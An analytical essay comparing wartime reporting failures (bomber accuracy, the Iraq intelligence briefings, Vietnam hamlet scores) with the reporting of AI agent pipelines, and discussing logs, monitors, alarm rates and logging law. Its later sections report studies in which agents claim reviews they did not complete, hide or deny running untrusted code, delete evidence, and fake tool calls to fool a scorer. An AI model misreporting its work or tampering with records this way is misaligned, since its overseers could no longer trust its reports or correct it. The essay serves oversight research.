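The most important figure that Lindemann had checked was the number of British night bombers reported to have attacked their targets. Commanders got this figure by adding up the crews' own reports. In August 1941 Lindemann's assistant David Bensusan-Butt compared those claims with 633 photographs that bombers had taken in June and July. He counted an aircraft as successful if it had come anywhere within five miles of its target, an area of more than 75 square miles.

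| Aircraft reported to have attacked | Share that came within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Any target, no moon | 1 in 15 |

About a third of the aircraft that set out never claimed an attack. When Butt included them, the overall share fell to roughly 22 per cent.

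The crews had not lied. A crew that is lost in the dark and sees a burning town below may sincerely report that it has found the target. The error was already in the crew's report before anyone above could soften it, so Churchill would have been just as wrong if he had read every report himself. The camera helped because it recorded the ground regardless of where the crew thought they were, much as a machine-written log records an AI agent's actions regardless of what the agent reports.

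Bomber Command objected to the figures. Its head, Richard Peirse, thought they were too low to explain the damage he believed his bombers had done. Yet in October 1940 he had estimated that only one aircraft in three reached the primary target on shorter raids, and one in five on longer ones. His senior staff officer said the weather had been unusually bad and squadron commanders tended to give cameras to the crews they trusted least. Arthur Harris, who later led the command, thought the cameras went to the best crews. A fairer criticism was that nearly half of the photographs were not taken at the moment of bombing.

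Lindemann told Churchill that the figures were striking, however inaccurate they might be, and Charles Portal, the head of the air force, accepted that night navigation was perhaps his greatest operational problem. The air force turned to scientists for better ways of finding targets. It also moved towards bombing whole towns, because it now knew it could not hit anything smaller at night.

A personal staff can also be wrong, and its closeness to the leader makes its errors hard to correct. In March 1942 Lindemann estimated that bombing could make about a third of Germans homeless. Two other government scientists, Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett, thought he had overstated the likely destruction five- or sixfold, but neither had his access to Churchill. Lindemann could change his mind about other people's figures. On 10 June 1941 Lindemann (1941) sent Churchill several "doubtful" points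 in the Air Ministry's comparison of British and German air strength, but by 28 June he was advising Churchill that the Air Staff's figures were generally reliable.

### Looking for a link between Iraq and al-Qaeda

Unlike Butt, who set out to check whether a claim was true, American defence officials in 2002 started with a claim they wanted to support. That January Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, complained that the department was making little progress in compiling intelligence on links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Staff working for Douglas Feith, the under secretary for policy, went back through the intelligence reports themselves and prepared a briefing.

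The briefing from Feith's office described a "mature, symbiotic relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Its list of known contacts included a meeting in Prague in April 2001 between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, who later led the hijackers of 11 September. The intelligence agencies had the same reports but thought the evidence of cooperation was much weaker. A senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed with more than half of the 26 points in an earlier paper from Feith's office. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that the evidence did not support the story of the Prague meeting. In 2006 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that Saddam Hussein had distrusted al-Qaeda and refused its requests for help.

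Feith's staff presented the briefing to the defense secretary, the director of the CIA and, in September 2002, senior White House officials. The White House version included a slide on "fundamental problems" in how the agencies assessed such information. The staff left that slide out when they briefed the CIA's director, who was best placed to answer it.

In 2007, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the work was lawful but inappropriate, because it presented intelligence assessments without clearly showing that they differed from the agencies' consensus. The policy office replied that Wolfowitz had asked for the work and that officials should be free to challenge analysts.

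That reply has some force, since the analysts made a far larger mistake. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It also found that the president's daily briefs had been more alarmist and less nuanced than the agencies' full estimate. The officials would have done better to trust the analysts about al-Qaeda and to read the reporting behind the summaries about weapons, but nobody could have known that in advance.

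Leaders can avoid searching the way Feith's staff did. Suppose the agencies hold 1,000 reports on two parties that are not cooperating, and 3 per cent of the reports wrongly suggest that they are. A reader who searches for evidence of cooperation will find 30 reports, enough for an impressive briefing. To judge those 30 reports, she has to know about the other 970 and ask how many misleading reports she should expect even if the parties are not cooperating. Analysts who follow the subject every day have a rough idea of that number. A leader who reads the originals can use their knowledge by showing them her conclusion, and the objections to it, before she acts.

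### Scoring the hamlets of Vietnam

Even a record made at the time of an event can be wrong. On 18 December 1939, 22 British bombers fought German fighters near Heligoland. The Germans believed their fighters had shot down 34 bombers, but the British lost 12. The British believed they had destroyed 12 fighters, but German records show between two and four losses. Presumably several men fired at the same aircraft and each counted it.

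Mistakes of that kind are honest, but some records from the Vietnam War were kept by people who had more reason to want a particular answer. *The War in Numbers* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, explains that the United States relied heavily on statistics because it could not measure progress against guerrillas by the cities it captured. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who had worked on statistical analysis for the air force in the Second World War, was eager for briefings full of statistics.

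From 1967 the Hamlet Evaluation System produced a monthly score for each of more than 12,000 hamlets. The American adviser in each district, usually an army officer, graded every contested or government-held hamlet from A to E on 18 indicators. Nine concerned security, such as guerrilla attacks and the strength of local defences. The other nine concerned development, such as local government, schools and the economy. A computer converted the letters into numbers, from 5 for an A to 1 for an E, and averaged them:

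score = (sum of the 18 grades) / 18.

Officials then added up the people living in hamlets with an overall A, B or C and reported them as living in relative security.

The average could hide poor security, which was what a commander most needed to know about. If a hamlet scored D on all nine security indicators and B on all nine development indicators, its score was (9 × 2 + 9 × 4) / 18 = 3, a C, so it counted as relatively secure. RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* found that two factors, security and development, accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation the indicators shared, which is a good reason to report a separate score for each.

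In January 1968 American officials estimated that about 67 per cent of South Vietnam's population lived in relatively secure areas. At the end of that month communist forces attacked most of the country's large cities in the Tet offensive. Officials could hardly have predicted the offensive from the hamlet scores, which described the countryside and not the enemy's plans.

An adviser had about fifty hamlets to grade. He typically stayed for a year or less and spoke little Vietnamese, so he relied on the South Vietnamese district chief for information about many of them. Both men's superiors wanted to see progress, and an adviser whose hamlets were getting worse would probably have to explain why.

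An army team examined the system in 1968 by comparing advisers' grades with assessments by villagers, hamlet chiefs and outside analysts. The team judged it broadly sound for following trends across the country and less dependable for rating single hamlets, a better result than its reputation would suggest. But a trend is reliable only if the bias stays constant, and pressure to show progress tends to grow when a war is going badly.

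The designers later tried to stop advisers from setting the final grade themselves. In the next version, dated 1969 to 1971 in NARA's guide to the surviving files (2023), the adviser answered specific questions about events and conditions, and a computer calculated the grade. *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)*, a page based on the official manuals, lists a program called "Bayesian Score". In a Bayesian calculation, each answer raises or lowers the probability of every possible grade. This would have made it harder for an adviser to aim for a particular grade, though he still supplied every answer.

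Other statistics from the war suggest that a figure's accuracy depended on how it was used. American troop numbers and casualties were relatively accurate, according to *The War in Numbers*. South Vietnamese units listed more men than were serving, and counts of enemy dead were inflated. Commanders gained nothing by inventing American casualties, but a high count of enemy dead looked like success.

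### Why closer reading can spoil the record

*Incentives and Information Quality in Defense Management* (1976), a report by the economist J. A. Stockfisch for the research organisation RAND, gives a general explanation of why subordinates distort their reports. They know that their superiors will use what they report to set their next targets, divide up money and judge their performance, so they have reason to hide spare capacity and overstate their needs. A department that reports honestly will also look worse than a rival that exaggerates.

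Much filtering involves no outright falsification. Officials who combine figures for the next level up often adjust them, arguing that people higher up would not understand local conditions. Organisations also avoid collecting information that might embarrass a favoured programme.

Stockfisch doubted that closer scrutiny would help. He argued that as auditors look further into an organisation, the people who run it start to manipulate the finer details, and the distortion spreads to records that nobody previously had a reason to alter. A leader who demands raw data to avoid slanted summaries may therefore find that the data has been slanted too. Even a superior who received every detail could make little use of it without a model of how the details fit together.

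He thought military analysis had worked better in the Second World War, when resources were scarce and people in the field had to learn what worked in order to survive. After the war, the services used analysis to argue for their budgets, often with models of combat that nobody had tested. This contrast is a little overstated, since Bomber Command resisted the evidence from Butt's photographs in the middle of the war. Its crews needed to know where their bombs were falling, but its commanders were asking for 4,000 heavy bombers.

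Stockfisch wanted to give each service a larger fixed budget and more freedom to spend it, so that the service would benefit from finding out what worked. This could improve the information a service collects for itself, but the service would still have reason to make itself look good when seeking its next budget.

His argument implies that a figure is no longer raw once superiors use it to judge the person who produces it, even if he writes it down right after the event. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975, and people now call the general principle Goodhart's law. Blanken and Lepore's *Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (2012) treats the problem as one of information versus incentives. A leader can reduce the problem by keeping some figures for learning only, but subordinates have to believe that she will never use them to decide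 promotions.

A more practical reply is to collect several measures from different sources. In Vietnam, an adviser could raise his own grades, but he had less influence over what villagers told the Vietnamese interviewers the Americans began sending out in 1969. If grades rose while villagers reported more danger, somebody had to explain the difference. As with any second channel, the sources have to be independent, because three figures from the same district chief are little better than one.

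Churchill at one point wanted all statistics concentrated in his own branch, so that ministers would stop arguing from different numbers. Such arguments do waste a great deal of a cabinet's time, but Butt could expose the error about the bombers only because there was a second set of evidence, independent of the crews' reports.

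## Logs and telemetry beneath AI agents' summaries

The cameras on British bombers were useful because the crews did not write the record. An agent pipeline produces several records as it runs, and a principal who doubts the final report can check them. A record is more useful for checking the agent's report the less the agent had to do with writing it.

### Three layers of record

The agent's own notes are the record closest to the final report. Many agents keep a to-do list or a progress file, and most write out some reasoning between actions. An agent can be more candid in these notes than in its report. For example, the agent that invented a drug dose had first logged that it found none. But the agent can rewrite its notes at any time, and a tick beside "run tests" doesn't prove that the tests ran.

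The layer below the notes is the transcript, which is written by the harness, the program that runs the agent. According to Reid and colleagues, the model plans, and the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input. Every tool call passes through the harness, so it can record each call and result without the agent's cooperation. But the agent still wrote every message and command in the transcript, and a result shows only what the tool sent back, which could be one line from a script that changed a hundred files.

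Telemetry comes from the systems around the agent. The operating system can log every file that a program creates, changes or deletes, a network gateway can log every connection, and a database can log every query. These logs don't depend on the agent's own description of what it did, but they exist only where someone has installed them. If ten running copies of an agent share an account, the log won't show which one acted, which is another reason to give each copy its own identity.

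| Record | Who writes it | Who could alter it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's notes | The agent | The agent, at any time | Whether the work took place |
| Transcript | The harness | Anyone who can write to the place where the harness stores it, sometimes including the agent | What a tool did beyond the result it returned |
| Telemetry | The operating system, network or tool | Administrators, and any agent with their permissions | What an action was for, and anything outside its coverage |

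### One false claim, followed downwards

Suppose a worker agent reports that a new version of a program passed all 340 of its tests. If the principal then checks the agent's progress file and finds a tick beside "run tests", she has learned almost nothing, because the agent wrote both the report and the file.

The transcript is more informative because it shows that the worker called the testing tool and that the tool returned "340 passed". A monitor that compared the report with the transcript would accept the claim and correctly conclude that the worker had reported the result it received.

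The operating system's log shows that no test program started that afternoon. The tool had opened a results file from the previous day and returned the old version's score. The worker reported honestly, but the claim is false, and the fix is to change the tool's settings. If the transcript had contained no test call, the principal could have stopped at the transcript and looked for the fault in the worker.

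Even the operating system's log leaves open whether the 340 tests check anything important. It has no entry for a test that nobody wrote.

### Reviews of unopened files

Many false claims can be found with a shallower search. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with their transcripts on five tasks called OverclaimBench. In each task, an agent had to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. The agents audited the security of a billing service, reviewed the settings of a cloud system, judged whether a payments service was ready for release, vetted 240 mathematical proofs, and planned a software team's next stretch of work from 519 documents.

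Nothing was broken or missing, unlike in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Even the largest collection filled only 76 per cent of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the eight proprietary models. The prompts did not pressure the agents to lie and asked them to say how they had scoped their review, so an agent that skipped files could still be honest by saying so.

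The researchers tested twelve models, eight proprietary and four with weights anyone can download. Each proprietary model ran in its maker's own software. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

Software listed every line that appeared in only one file in the collection, then counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines turned up in the agent's tool results. The agent could have opened the file, searched it or printed a hundred files at once, but seeing the file's name in a list did not count. The test is lenient, since one line from a thousand-line file is enough to pass. A judge model then read each report alongside the list of untouched files and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap.

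The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each collection, such as a backup job that reported success while failing.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

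Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per cent of runs. Of the reports on those incomplete reviews, 80.4 per cent were misleading because they either claimed the review was complete or did not mention the untouched files. This rate ranged from 59.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 made 36 false claims but mentioned every gap, while Grok-4.6 made 8 false claims and left 54 gaps unmentioned. A detector that compares each claim in a report with the transcript would find little wrong with Grok-4.6's reports, because an omission contains no claim to compare. The principal would need a separate check that starts from the task and identifies which files the agent never touched.

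Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. Some of that difference may come from the tasks, because the figures pool all five and some defects were harder to find than others. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects of all, though their readers knew that somebody had to look again. Pooling affects their figure too, because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were especially hard to spot.

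Even when the agent touched every file, it saw fewer than half of the unique lines in 17.8 per cent of those runs.

These rates describe demanding reviews, not agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results look worse. Five tasks is also a small sample, even though each agent repeated them.

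After an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released later, still gave misleading accounts of 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews. Nobody knows what the rate would have been without the training, but learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it left a tedious one unfinished.

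### What delegation changed

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether a hierarchy of agents would do better. Six of the models repeated the five tasks in 1,200 further runs. The instructions required the agent to delegate substantial parts of the review to worker agents in half of these runs and forbade delegation in the other half. A file counted as touched if the orchestrator or a worker touched it.

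| | Workers forbidden | Workers required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Unique lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that left a file untouched | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Share of those incomplete reviews that misled | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The last row follows from the two above it. It makes delegation look better than Smyth and colleagues' summary does, since the summary stresses that delegating did not make incomplete reviews more honest. A principal who receives one report is less likely to be misled when the orchestrator uses workers, simply because more of the reviews are complete.

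The rise from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent is harder to interpret. Delegation completed many reviews that would otherwise have had gaps, so the incomplete reviews in the two columns are not directly comparable. The misleading reports also changed in form. Among incomplete reviews, explicit claims of completeness fell from 60.5 to 50.3 per cent, while unmentioned gaps rose from about 20 to 43.5 per cent. An orchestrator that receives only its workers' reports may have no record of which files they skipped. The software does have that record, and it could give the orchestrator and the principal a list of untouched files before either reads the summary.

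Such a list has to draw on every worker's transcript. The programs that run these agents store workers' sessions separately, so the researchers had to collect and merge them before they could measure anything. Someone who read only the orchestrator's transcript would wrongly conclude that no agent had opened the files the workers read. The orchestrator's own account is not a good substitute, since Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on workers' claims without verifying them.

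### What the file system recorded

The transcript was enough for OverclaimBench because reading a file produces a tool result. Other events are side effects of a command and may leave no trace in its result. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built FaithDetector, studied such events in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*. They gave 15 models a simple data-processing task in a folder that also contained untrusted code. The code was harmless and only left a marker file when it ran. A monitor outside the agent's environment logged every file that was created, changed, renamed or deleted.

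The untrusted code ran in 62 of the 90 trials. The final report did not mention the security problem in 49 of those 62 trials and mentioned it in the other 13. Three of those 13 reports denied that the code had run, although the logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions.

In 46 of the 62 trials, the agent showed awareness of the risk in its transcript, but only 13 reports mentioned the problem. At least 33 agents therefore noticed a sign of trouble and left it out, so ignorance explains only some of the omissions. The three denials are harder to judge, because an agent may sincerely believe that it avoided running the code.

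Checking the folder after each trial would not have reliably shown whether the code had run. In ten trials, the marker was gone by the end because the agent had deleted it (six trials) or overwritten it (four). In another trial, the code never ran, but the agent happened to save its own report under the marker's name, so a check for the marker alone would have raised a false alarm. Yang and colleagues counted the code as having run only when both the file-system log and the command history confirmed it.

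Six trials per model are too few to rank the models reliably, though GPT-6 Astra was the only one that never ran the code. All the agents used the same basic harness and had no network access. The researchers also knew which file event to look for, which a principal would not. In ordinary work, the nineteen lines that contradict a report could be among many thousands of others, and nobody would have a reason to search for them.

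### Records an agent can write to

Agents can tamper with transcripts as well as files. In one incident, agents that OpenAI meant to run in isolation hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. According to Smyth and colleagues, an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

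A transcript that an agent can write to is therefore poor evidence on its own. The usual protection is to send each entry, as it happens, to storage where the agent can neither change nor delete it. Engineers can also chain the entries together. For each entry eₙ the software computes a fingerprint

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ),

where H is a function that gives a completely different result if anything in its input changes. Altering an old entry then changes every fingerprint after it. An agent that controls the whole log could recompute them all, so a copy of the latest fingerprint has to be somewhere else. Chaining does nothing about an entry that was false when the software recorded it, such as a faked tool call.

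A second record is the better defence against false entries. If the transcript lists twelve file changes and the operating system's log lists fifteen, somebody has to explain the other three. This check fails if the agent has obtained the administrator's password for both records.

Stockfisch's warning that scrutiny spreads distortion into the underlying records applies here too. If developers reward agents for transcripts in which monitors find nothing wrong, the agents may learn to produce clean-looking transcripts. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping both monitors' scores and the content of messages between agents out of the training signal.

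### Actions without reasons

A log can show that an agent opened a file, but not that it checked what the file said. In a side experiment, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and said it had checked the argument line by line. Any transcript would confirm that the model had read the file. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory.

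In the main experiment, agents reported 83.2 per cent of the planted defects when all of the evidence had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8 per cent when it had not. They therefore left unreported about one in six of the defects they had enough evidence to find. The transcript contains the evidence for these defects, but neither it nor the final report shows whether the agent overlooked them, forgot them or thought them unimportant.

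The agent's written reasoning sometimes helps. Reid and colleagues call it one of the best tools available for understanding an agent's decisions, but note that it can differ from the strategy the agent follows. It is also part of the agent's own notes and shares their weakness, and some models reveal very little of it. In the file-system study, the log proves that some agents deleted the marker, but not whether they were tidying up or hiding something. A developer who wants to stop the behaviour probably needs to know which it was, though a principal who only wants to know whether the code ran does not.

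### The cost of watching everything

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a standard argument from economics to explain why the principal doesn't read all the records. In a principal-agent problem, one party delegates work to another who knows more about it and may have different aims. To be fully informed, the principal would have to see and process every tool call, document and line of reasoning from every agent.

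If checking an agent's work takes a human principal longer than doing it herself, delegating it saves her no time. The proof collection in OverclaimBench came to about 381,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 19 hours to read it. The transcript of an agent that read the whole collection would be even longer, since it would include the full collection.

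An orchestrator can keep reading logs for longer than a person would, but its context window is limited. If ten workers each fill a window of the same size, their combined records are ten times what it can hold at once. It could read them in pieces, but models tend to lose details in long texts, and reading everything would repeat the workers' job.

Rauba and colleagues answer the objection that better technology will let a supervisor observe everything by arguing that there would be little reason to delegate if monitoring took no effort. But people also delegate because someone else is better at the work, and checking an answer is often far easier than finding it.

 

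Their argument is sound for full observation but much weaker for checking a particular claim. Software found the untouched files in 1,140 OverclaimBench runs without anybody reading a transcript, because the researchers had decided beforehand what to look for. Finding a problem that nobody anticipated still takes a lot of work. A principal can therefore leave the predictable checks to software and spend her time reading a few randomly chosen transcripts in full, much as a busy leader can sample original reports.

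Even a few transcripts can be hard to follow. Reid and colleagues point out that when several agents contribute to a decision, no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. They recommend recording every handoff in a readable form that states the objective, sender, receiver and task. They also recommend tools that search, group and summarise the logs. Search is the safest of these because it returns the original entries, whereas a summarising tool puts another model between the principal and the record.

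They also suggest testing the logs by giving reviewers some completed tasks, asking them to reconstruct what happened and why, and measuring their accuracy and the time they take. An organisation that does this before an incident will find out whether its logs are usable in time to improve them.

### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system presents a risk and monitor it once it is in use. The article specifies a minimum set of events and details to record only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

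The EU AI Act's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires companies that provide such systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Article 26* puts the same duty on organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to those that belong to a regulated product, such as a medical device. Most systems on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

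The Act classifies systems largely by use, so a pipeline that screens job applicants will need logs, but the same pipeline generally will not if it plans a software team's work. Article 12 also does not require anyone to compare the logs with an agent's final report, so a company could keep complete logs for six months, never read them, and still be misled by the agent's summaries.

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Logging rules for those systems must therefore come from other sources, even though the reporting failures of armies and intelligence agencies are among the best documented.

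### American rules for weapons

The main US rules on autonomy in weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires AI in such weapons to follow the department's ethical principles for AI. One of these, traceability, means that the relevant personnel should understand the technology and have auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Traceability mainly concerns how a system was built and how it works, so a thoroughly documented system could still have no record of what it did on a particular day.

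The directive covers weapon systems, so an agent that only summarises intelligence for a headquarters would ordinarily fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That change could bring more of the software that informs targeting decisions under the directive.

The directive's 2023 wording may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared that summer.

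### Standards for what to record

Engineers need more detail than an instruction to "record events". ISO/IEC's draft international standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common requirements and a shared way of organising the information. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that it had reached the final draft stage by June 2026. Its European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, had gone out for comment, with publication planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the first European logging duties apply.

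Both drafts deal with AI systems in general. For agents, the closest thing to a common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many companies use to record what their software does. Its published conventions for recording model calls and agents' tool use let a company combine records from different suppliers, but recording the text of the messages is optional. Without that text, a log can show that a worker called a tool at 14:02 and waited three seconds for an answer, but not what the answer was.

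A company that buys an agent system can ask for more thorough logging in the contract. For each action, the log should record at least which agent acted, which agent started that agent, the tool call and the full result. The supplier should store the log where no agent in the pipeline has permission to write.

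## What each remedy catches in one agent pipeline

A headquarters that keeps thorough logs still has to decide who or what will read them and which other remedies to add. These choices are easiest to compare in a single pipeline. The pipeline below and its numbers are invented, except for numbers attributed to a named source.

A military headquarters wants to know each morning which of its vehicles are fit for use. A thousand worker agents each read the maintenance records of one vehicle and write a report. A middle agent merges the reports for each battalion, a top agent writes the summary, and an officer reads it. Some records show a failure, such as a truck that did not pass its brake test. The worker discloses the failure with probability 0.7, the middle agent keeps it with probability 0.6, and the top agent keeps it with probability 0.8. The chance that the officer learns of it is

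0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336,

so she hears about 34 per cent of the failures.

### Adding a copy and a monitor

If the software also sends her each worker's report word for word, and she reads them all, she learns of everything the workers disclosed, which is 70 per cent. The usual formula for two independent channels gives a better figure:

1 − (1 − 0.336)(1 − 0.7) = 0.80.

That figure is wrong because both channels depend on what the workers disclose. Of every 100 failures, the workers disclose 70. All 70 appear in the copies, and 34 of them also appear in the summary. The formula counts about ten of the 30 undisclosed failures as caught by the summary, but the agents that wrote the summary were never told about them.

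To reach those 30, the headquarters needs a monitor agent that reads the transcripts. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of what the workers omitted, the share that reaches headquarters is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. If it shares the workers' blind spots and catches only half, the share is 0.85.

| What the officer receives | Share of failures that reach her |
|---|---|
| Summary only | 34% |
| Summary and monitor | 61% |
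| Summary and copies | 70% |
| Summary, copies and a monitor that catches half of the omissions | 85% |
| Summary, copies and a monitor that catches 90% of the omissions | 97% |

The monitor does much less without the copies. It compares each worker's report with that worker's transcript, so it raises no alarm when the worker reported a failure and the middle agent left it out. A monitor that compared the officer's summary with the transcripts could catch those omissions too. At the same 90 per cent catch rate, it would bring the total to 93 per cent without any copies, but it would have to trace every line of the summary back through hundreds of transcripts.

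### When two readers miss the same failure

A monitor's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much it will add to the workers' reports. Suppose the workers omit 30 of every 100 failures, and a supplier shows that its monitor finds 85 of the 100. If the 15 it misses are all among the omitted 30, the monitor catches only half of the failures that the officer needs it for.

Overlap of this kind is common. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) compared the mistakes of two agents on 82,332 triage cases. Each agent was wrong in roughly a fifth of cases. Both were wrong in 13.4 per cent, compared with the 3.8 per cent expected if their mistakes had been independent. When one agent erred, the other also erred nearly 70 per cent of the time. Sending only the disagreements to a person would have missed 91 per cent of the system's dangerous underestimates, because the agents agreed in those cases.

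Part of the overlap in errors comes from using similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer and between individually accurate models, so better models may make it worse. Another part comes from cases that are hard for every model. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), language models had to interpret what their teammates were doing. A statistical model using only the difficulty of interpreting each teammate and the accuracy of each language model predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. Mixing different models did not remove this part of the overlap.

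OpenAI runs several monitors, some built on older models, over each internal coding agent session, according to its researcher's comments under *How we monitor internal coding agents*. This should help with errors peculiar to one model, but it will not help much if a mechanic recorded the brake failure in an abbreviation that every model misreads. Headquarters then needs different evidence, such as orders for spare parts. If a battalion reports no brake trouble but has ordered six sets of brakes, headquarters has reason to question the report.

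### Ninety-three alarms a day

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 reports hide a failure. Workers omit 30 per cent of failures, so there are about 167 failures a day, and workers disclose 117 of them. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the hidden failures raises 45 true alarms. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 950 reports, it raises about 48 false alarms. Slightly more than half of its alarms are false, even though it classifies about 95 per cent of the reports correctly.

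At a minute each, 1,000 verbatim reports would take the officer nearly 17 hours to read, so she cannot really read them. She can read the 117 failures that workers entered in a separate field, which takes about two hours. Alarms take longer, because she has to open the transcript and decide who is right. At ten minutes each, the 93 alarms would take fifteen and a half hours, and she has time for only 30 of them.

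If she picks the 30 at random, about 15 will be true. She then knows of 132 of the 167 failures, or 79 per cent rather than 97. The weaker monitor, which catches only half of the omissions, would have given her 76 per cent. The gap between the monitors shrinks from twelve percentage points to three because her time is now the limit. At this point, a second officer or fewer false alarms would help her more than a better model.

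Real error rates show how much the false alarms matter. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that blocks a coding agent's dangerous commands. A fast filter checks each command first and errs towards blocking. If it flags a command, the same model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides. On 10,000 ordinary actions, the second check cut false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. Blocking commands is a different task from finding omissions in reports, but the rates can be applied to the officer's problem.

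| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Hidden failures found in 30 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 45 | 48 | 15 |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 47 | 81 | 11 |
| Anthropic's filter with the second look | 42 | 4 | 27 |

She finds the most failures when she uses the monitor that misses the most, because she then spends hardly any of her 30 checks on sound reports. She could get some of the same benefit by having the monitor rank its alarms by confidence, if its more confident alarms are more likely to be correct.

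As the workers improve, false alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms. If only five reports a day hid a failure, the invented monitor would raise four or five true alarms and 50 false ones. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that benchmarks contain far more bad cases than real use does, so the share of true alarms in a benchmark is a poor guide to the share in practice. For example, 91 per cent of FaithDetector's alarms were right when a fifth of the claims were false. With the same error rates and one false claim in twenty, about two-thirds would be right. The share can be much lower in computer security. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation in which about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack.

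The benchmark recommends setting the monitor's threshold according to how many cases people can review. This is sounder than first choosing a catch rate that looks good, which may flag more cases than people have time to review.

### Reading on when tired

The officer could of course work late and go through all 93 alarms. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a capacity C and then becomes less reliable. On review number n, the chance that she recognises a real danger is

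r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

With C at 30, the officer would find about 28 of the 45 true alarms, more than the 15 she finds by stopping at 30. But she would also approve the other 17, so nobody would look at them again.

Turan simulated a guard program that decided which of 125 coding-agent actions to send to a human reviewer with a capacity of 25. When the guard sent 64 per cent of the actions for review, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent all of them, 57 per cent got through, because the harmless actions used up the reviewer's attention. Turan acknowledges that this follows directly from his assumption that people tire, and he did not fit the fatigue curve to real reviewers.

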